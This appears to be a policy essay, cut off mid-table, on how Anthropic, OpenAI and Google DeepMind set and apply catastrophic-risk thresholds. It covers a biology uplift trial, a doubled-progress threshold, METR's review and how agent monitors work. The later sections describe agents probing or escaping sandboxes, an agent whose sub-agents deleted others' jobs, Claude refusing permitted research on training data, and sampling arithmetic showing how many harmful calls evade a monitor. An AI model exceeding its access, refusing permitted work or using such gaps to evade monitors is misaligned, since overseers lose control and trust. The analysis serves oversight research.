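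The classifiers used as a precaution also block legitimate biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both research and weapons. A company that can't settle whether the threshold has been passed can still make its safeguards less disruptive to legitimate research, which is often easier. But the 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through.

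### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, working alone and without instruction on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

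The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
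| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Among people who attended nearly every session, its lead in cell culture was significant (80% to 63%). A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.7 to 2.6). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

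The main result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

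Significance tests also guard against the wrong error for this purpose. They limit false alarms, in which researchers report an effect that isn't there, but a company that has to rule out danger needs to know the largest effect still consistent with the data. That was about a 2.6-fold increase, both for the pooled tasks and in the planned comparison for the three core tasks.

The trial shows why knowledge tests can exaggerate the danger. The models often gave wrong information on the task that required analyzing genetic sequences, and people who used them more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some of these limits may disappear as models improve and people get better at using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they also gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials,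 which someone working in secret would have to obtain.

The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial began on June 26, 2025, mostly with models released that spring or earlier, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. At 18-fold annual growth, effective compute would have risen about 6.5-fold between the first session and the paper, more than the entire 2023 buffer. At ninefold annual growth, it would have risen about fourfold, enough to require the next test.

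Researchers could save some of that time by reporting results as each task finished, or by keeping a laboratory and volunteers ready. They can't shorten the work itself much, because cells take time to grow and novices need time to learn. Releases are also close together now. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so an eight-week trial of the first would have ended around when the second came out, before anyone had analyzed the data.

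### The latest models and the next threshold

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having passed the original threshold, CB-1, which covers known weapons. It is unclear whether they have also reached CB-2, which covers novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the rare experts now needed to develop a weapon that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

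In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic sells its latest model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

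Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to complete a biology task with the new model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgment. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2. He objected that Anthropic had not said what number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

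Most participants also said they could not have finished in time without the model. Hong and colleagues' trial gives a reason to discount such answers. Over its eight weeks, people without AI models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with AI models became less convinced that the models helped. The graders' estimate is better evidence, but it is also a guess about work that nobody did.

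Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic is expected to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. The 2025 version would have required it to show that the model was sufficiently far from CB-2's predecessor, and a "much less clear" judgment might not have met that standard. Anthropic's planned response to CB-2 is fairly modest. It would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. The policy also recommends that all leading developers make theft difficult even for well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

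### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also classified models under this kind of uncertainty. Its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, rates a model "High" in biology if it could give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. That help is measured against the tools available in 2021, so later AI models don't raise the baseline. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. It did the same with GPT-5 the following month.

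Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets limits called "critical capability levels", which correspond to Anthropic's thresholds. It also sets separate alert thresholds for its early warning tests. These are setpoints, meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next tests. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

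| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company concluded | It could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold | It had no definitive proof that the model had reached High | The model had reached an early warning |
| Effect on the rule | Treat the threshold as passed | Treat the model as High | Investigate whether it has reached the critical level |

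Google DeepMind's approach has the advantage that an alarm doesn't commit the company to claiming the model is dangerous. But an early warning is useful only if someone can resolve it before the model reaches the critical level. If further tests take as long as a laboratory trial, the company has to choose its safeguards before it has the answer, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

### Whether to fix the trigger as a number

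*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each policy on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the policy used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

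They want each company to state the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate. It should then choose measurable indicators of danger, each paired with a required level of protection, and add a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. If a company can't reach the required protection, it should pause. Outsiders could then see when it had weakened its standards or broken its own rule. Anthropic's history supports this argument. Its 2023 policy was specific enough for the company to find and report that it had tested three days late, a breach too small for anyone to detect under a promise to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

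Anthropic replies that fixed tests go out of date. A test chosen in advance may miss a new danger or trigger well before a real one, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each in advance. Anthropic still wanted a precise buffer but said the science wasn't mature enough to support one. The quick biology tests support this, since models now pass most of them and the company still can't tell how dangerous the models are.

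A company may also avoid announcing that a model has passed a threshold if the announcement would force it to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for its 2026 rewrite, which dropped the commitment to pause. They worry that the change makes the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely, but they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. The law may add to the incentive to be vague, because a numerical promise is the easiest kind to prove broken. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework.

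Anthropic's reply is a better argument against fixing the test than against fixing the limit. Nuclear engineers kept a numerical limit for the fuel while they changed the instruments, correlations and settings that protected it. An AI company could likewise define "significantly help" as, for example, doubling a novice's chance of success compared with 2023 tools, and state how confident it must be that a model stays below that limit. It could then replace the tests whenever better ones appeared. Choosing doubling rather than tripling would be partly arbitrary, because nobody knows how many people would try to make a weapon or how often they would succeed.

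Even an arbitrary limit would have made the novice trial easier to use. With a limit of two, the trial could not have ruled out that the mid-2025 models exceeded it, so the safeguards would have stayed on. With a limit of three, the trial would have been fairly good evidence that the models were below it, at least for novices doing that kind of work. Neither result would apply to the models on sale when the paper came out, so the company would still need a margin for how much models had improved since the trial.

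## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of AI progress

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. To apply it, the company has to judge whether AI is improving twice as fast as it used to, and whether automated research is the reason. It can't determine either by testing a single model. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to reach the threshold, and a researcher who had read the public evidence argued that it already had.

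### What the rule requires

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

For that, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company compares the current rate with two others, and it has to be at least twice as high as both:

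rate now ≥ 2 × the larger of (rate expected without significant AI help, fastest extended rate seen without it)

"Extended" means lasting at least three generations of models. A doubled rate means two years of ordinary progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate, not 18-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

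Anthropic cares about the rate of AI progress because fast enough progress could very quickly bring every other danger in the policy, including biological weapons. At the threshold, it plans to log and analyze all critical development work, examine Claude's behavior systematically and complete ambitious research on security. Reaching the threshold does not in itself require a pause, but if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

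### A slope and a cause

The rule depends on two things nobody can observe directly. The first is the rate of AI progress, which takes several models to estimate. The second is whether help from AI caused that rate to rise, which requires estimating how fast the same company would have progressed with the same chips and staff but without that help. Hospitals face a similar problem when they try to count the illnesses their alerts prevented.

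Measuring more models gives a better estimate of how fast capabilities are growing but does little to identify the cause, because a company that automates its research is usually also hiring, buying chips and trying new training methods. The growth rate nearly doubled around April 2024, before AI did much research, so a rule based on that rate alone would have given a false alarm. Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of capability and found that three had accelerated, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

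Anthropic could withhold AI tools from randomly chosen projects and compare their speed with that of the other projects. This would measure the tools' effect on individual projects, but not on the pace of the whole company, because teams share discoveries and compete for the same computers.

Anthropic has struggled to define the threshold. It first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, then split it in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the test for the doubled-rate threshold in April (version 3.1), describing the changes as mostly clarifications but partly substantive.

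In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that automation doesn't meet the threshold if it only keeps progress at its usual rate. Suppose AI would have improved by only 7 points a year without automated research, but automation kept the rate at its usual 14. Automation has doubled the rate, but the scores show only the usual yearly gain. Anthropic excluded such cases because the trend might simply continue. It wants to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

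The exclusion makes sense if whatever is slowing progress will last. If the cause is temporary, such as a chip shortage, progress could jump as soon as it ends, and the rule would have given no warning. Version 3.4 was still the latest on November 6, when *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applied it to new evidence from inside the company.

### Turning test scores into a trend

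To estimate a slope, analysts need a single scale for models released years apart, which have rarely taken the same tests. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together:

share of tasks solved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply results improve as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty solves half the tasks. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty solves 73%, and one 30 points above it solves 95%. If enough models and tests overlap, a computer can find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results. Analysts then plot each model's C against its date and fit a line, whose slope is the rate of progress in points per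 year.

Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

The formula also shows why a test measures capability less precisely once models do well on it, at which point researchers call the test saturated. At 95%, a large gain in capability changes the score very little. A test that can measure a model's capability to within 2 points when the model solves half the tasks has an error of about 4.6 points when it solves 95%.

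### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 13.6 points a year, and the rate doubles just as the company finishes a new model. It finishes two more at three-month intervals, and each model's score has a typical error of 2 points.

With three evenly spaced models, the slope of the best-fitting line is the difference between the last score and the first, divided by half a year. The error in that difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, so the error in the slope is 2.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 5.7 points a year. The doubling added 13.6 points a year, which is 2.4 times the error. By then, six months have passed, and the models have made as much progress as they would have made in a year at the old rate.

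| Months since the rate doubled | Models | Doubling ÷ error in the slope | Chance of detecting a change | Progress, in months at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 33% | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 78% | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 3.8 | 98% | 18 |

The fourth column assumes a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

Detecting a change is easier than showing that the rate has doubled. If the true rate is exactly double, half of all estimates will fall below double, however many models there are. To be 95% confident after six months that the rate had at least doubled, Anthropic would need an estimate of 27.2 + (1.645 × 5.7), or about 36.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the old rate.

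A cautious company would subtract the margin instead and act at 27.2 − 9.3, or about 17.9 points a year, which is 1.3 times the old rate. Even if the rate of progress had not changed, the estimate would exceed that setpoint 22% of the time. The margin formula also includes an allowance for the lag, but that depends on how fast the rate can rise, and nobody has an upper limit for that when AI speeds up its own development.

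The example is also simpler than real data because it assumes that the analyst knows the old rate exactly and knows when it changed. Anthropic's figures from April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, show how much the choice of date matters. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than four times the earlier rate. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the higher rate mostly reflected one model's result.

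### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first under the rewritten policy, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

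METR thought the survey provided little evidence. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no, but that mistake mattered less than the sample size. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer no, we can be 95% confident only that at most 17% of the staff would answer yes. Without the missing answer, that limit rises to 18%.

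METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. The tests are better evidence than the lack of public reports, since a company could automate its research for months before the public heard of it.

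METR also put Mythos Preview at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had other signs of acceleration by summer. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, Anthropic might still not have reached the threshold, because the rule concerns the rate of AI progress rather than output per researcher.

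The next Risk Report, published on August 14, covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the speed. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found noticeably less conviction in that rating than before, partly because the company's best task-based tests were now saturated.

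The confidential version of Anthropic's report was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

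METR was right about the wording. With only a few months of models, the index can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.6. Readers who saw only "not yet" would reasonably have assumed that the company had measured a gap.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks after that date, on November 5. If the rate of progress had doubled, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in those 16 weeks as they previously did in more than seven months.

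### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader study based on much more access. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined training compute, staffing, use of AI and test scores for unreleased models. They dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the trend included models that outsiders had never seen. They didn't ask to use those models.

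Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
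| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% range covers only errors in each model's score. Much of the wider range in the third row comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. So Lewis's objection about unequal units applies here. If ten points near the top of the scale represent less progress than ten points near the bottom, a doubled slope does not mean that the rate of progress has doubled.

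METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to tests than those of other companies. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would lower the baseline. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, not the average. If progress over some stretch of three generations ran 20% above the average, a rate 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the rate in that stretch.

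According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This made it much harder to argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, as one could with public models alone.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said AI let people try experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

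Readers can't check the 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the danger, but the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal.

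Some press coverage left out the uncertainty. In its summary, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, and METR didn't know how far the gains extended to less clearly specified work.

### Had Anthropic reached the threshold?

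In the same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because METR had found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

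Whether she is right depends partly on how one reads the rule. Her summary of it compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. But the rule also requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes would have raised the rate somewhat anyway:

| Rate compared with the earlier period | Rate without AI | Rate now ÷ rate without AI |
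|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

On this strict reading, METR's central estimate falls short of the threshold, which would be about 2.7 times the earlier rate. The rest of the rule fits Cotra's reading better. It includes a separate test of whether automation, rather than extra staff or compute, is plausibly behind a substantial part of the doubling. That test would be nearly pointless if the comparison had already removed the effects of extra staff and compute.

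The rule also depends on whether the trend is likely to bring further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this acceleration over the next year.

Cotra checked the result by asking how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work. In the policy's example, compute and better methods each contribute a threefold gain a year. For total growth to reach 81-fold while compute still grows threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' progress in one. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Tripling the pace of discovery with the same experimental compute then takes nine times as much labor (3²). For a pace two to three times as fast, she gets a range of four to nine times as much labor. She then raises her estimate to about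 ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's employees had said in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji reactions, that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Cotra's similar figure is also uncertain because it depends on how much of normal progress comes from methods. Kaplan thinks most of it does. If the share is 80%, methods need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double total progress. That takes about five times the labor, without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

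Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out Anthropic's policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

The evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold but doesn't establish it. Under the 2025 rule for biological weapons, this kind of doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards. Under the 2026 rule, this threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, so the stronger requirements don't apply while the doubt remains.

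### Outside review that waits for the answer

One of those requirements is outside review. Anthropic must have at least one independent organization examine a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the overall risk. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, decide whether the public version omits that much.

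The rule is circular because outsiders with access to internal data are well placed to judge whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, but the company doesn't have to bring them in until it concludes that it has. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but METR, which had seen the private figures, thought the models might already have reached the threshold. If Anthropic had done only what the policy required, METR might never have seen those figures.

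Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR anyway. It has also partly removed the circularity. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the trust demand an outside review whether or not the company has reached the threshold, and requires the trust to approve the reviewers. But the review can stay private, so the public might not learn the result.

A voluntary review is also easier to limit. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for data, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions. For a mandatory review, the policy lets Anthropic withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the redactions in the published report were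 justified. METR's review of the August report came out 12 weeks after the report did, though METR was also carrying out the broader assessment.

### Earlier and easier triggers

Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding requirements attached. There are several candidates:

| Sign | When Anthropic can see it | What it leaves out |
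|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | The same day | Whether the code leads to better models |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed | Within days | Delays elsewhere, such as waiting for a training run |
| Start of large-scale autonomous research | Immediately, because the company decides it | Acceleration while people still direct the work |
| Slope of the index | After about six months | The cause |

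The start of autonomous research would probably have come too late as a trigger, though it looks like the best one because nobody has to estimate anything. The policy already uses it to decide which unreleased models a Risk Report must cover. According to Bot Mutiny, METR judged in October 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but the rate of progress had probably doubled by then.

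Code counts and staff estimates are available early enough to inform the decision, but they are only indirectly linked to better models. By mid-2026, code output had risen eightfold and employees, in a later estimate, said they were working twelve times as fast, while the company's models were improving perhaps twice as fast as before. Anthropic could raise either number without improving a model, for example by letting Claude write longer code.

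The slope of the index shows a change later but is closer to what the rule is about. It would work best as a trigger for outside review if the company applied it whatever the cause of the change and set a low bar, such as the 1.3 times the old rate in the worked example. Reviewers with access to internal data could then investigate the cause. The 22% chance of a false alarm would be tolerable because a review takes relatively little work. METR's assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, plus the time of Anthropic's staff.

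With that bar, Anthropic's April estimate of 1.86 would have triggered a review four months before METR's staff arrived. The acceleration of 2024 would also have triggered a review, and the reviewers would probably have attributed the speedup to new training methods. Anthropic could wait until the full threshold is met before taking more expensive measures, such as its most ambitious security work.

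## Monitoring of AI agents that reports after the action

The thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern what its models could do, but the company also needs to know what they are doing, because it uses AI agents for much of its own programming and research. Other AI models therefore serve as runtime monitors, which either block an action in advance or review it afterwards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both kinds, under the headings "blocking interventions" and "asynchronous monitoring".

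### Checks before an action

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or open a web page. A blocking check runs after the request but before its execution. Anthropic runs many of its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what an agent can reach. It also uses classifiers to judge what its most autonomous agents are about to do, and has a model review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

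Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company added to its tests of hacking ability in August 2026. The classifier looks for agents that aggressively probe the test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. It can block a harmful action before that person reads the alert, but it also delays every harmless action while it checks it.

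### Reviews of the record

Anthropic's offline monitors check different kinds of activity at very different rates. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, quotes the shares:

| Activity by most internal users | What the monitor checks | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
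| Tool calls that might have serious effects, from the most common coding agents | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Instructions and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Claude Opus 4.6 runs the checks that look only at output, and the newer Opus 4.8 runs the other checks. Opus 4.8 also checks everything that Opus 4.6 flags. Both look for agents that deceive their users, sabotage a task, weaken the company's security or make themselves harder to observe. A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarizes the remaining flags. Researchers then read the records of about 50 agent runs a week and escalate the worrying ones.

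A low sampling rate can reveal a habit but will usually miss a single act. If a monitor checks each call with probability q, and an agent makes n harmful calls, the chance of checking at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a monitor checks a random 25% of an agent's calls, the agent has to make 11 harmful calls before the monitor has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it checks 5%, the agent has to make 59, and if it checks 0.2%, about 1,500. These figures assume that the monitor recognizes every harmful call it checks.

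Offline review can also cover a long series of actions. Anthropic has caught several attacks from stolen customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary for security specialists. This is one reason the company is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

### A score in place of intent

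Neither kind of monitor observes misalignment directly. Anthropic defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", something a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. It says such a computation "need not be observable". The monitor's score is therefore a proxy for a trigger variable that is hidden by definition.

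Even when an agent causes obvious damage, its intent may remain unclear. An employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs belonging to other people, which is how staff discovered that these agents were running. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm that. The company says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the incident.

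The monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. That reasoning is a better guide to intent if training has never rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to the grading process in 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Mythos 5. It believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

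Harmful actions are also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose agents make a million tool calls a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful calls and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises nine correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, which would leave 54 a day. But he notes that in two cases it discarded most of the correct alarms. If it discarded half of them here, staff would face about 410 alarms a week, roughly 30 of them correct, and they have time to read 50. Ranking the alarms by severity would help staff choose which 50 to read, but only if the ranking is good.

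Tired or hurried reviewers can add their own errors. When automated monitors flagged faulty training environments at Anthropic, people sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### How late a daily review is

Suppose a company reviews each day's records in one batch, and the review takes two hours. The result for an action just before the batch begins arrives two hours later. An action that just misses the batch has to wait for the next one, so its result takes 26 hours. If actions are spread evenly over the day, the average lag is

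24 ÷ 2 + 2 = 14 hours

More generally, with an interval T between batches and a processing time p, the average lag is T/2 + p and the longest is T + p.

That is fast enough to limit a slow harm. Suppose an agent corrupts 100 training records an hour and would continue for 30 days if nobody noticed, corrupting 72,000 in total. If the first review that covers its work identifies the problem and someone stops the agent immediately, it corrupts 1,400 records on average and 2,600 at most, so the review prevents at least 96% of the damage.

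Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to publish confidential data, and nobody can undo the publication. The daily review produces a result two hours after the action at the earliest, so it never prevents the harm. More frequent reviews don't help much. If the company reviewed records every hour and each review took five minutes, the average lag would fall to 35 minutes, but the result would arrive within ten minutes only if the action began in the last five minutes before a batch, which is one chance in 12. Even then, someone would have to read the alarm and react.

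Real lags can be much longer than a day. In April 2026, contractors at outside vendors gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, and kept it for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so only earlier detection could have shortened the access substantially.

In another case, staff running a controlled experiment asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones, and the staff discovered this three days later when someone read its notebook. They lost some research time because of the delay, but they could tolerate that, so a late review was adequate.

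### Sorting actions by how long they can be undone

Whether an action can wait for review depends on three times. Let t be the time from the start of the action until nobody can undo the harm at an acceptable cost. Let d be the longest lag of the review, and w the time people need to read an alarm and undo the action. Review afterwards is enough if

d + w < t

and if the company can tolerate the harm done in the meantime. Otherwise it should check the action in advance. The rule uses the longest lag, because an average of 14 hours doesn't help with an action whose review takes 26.

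With a daily review and four hours to respond, d + w is 30 hours:

| Action | Time in which people can undo it | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
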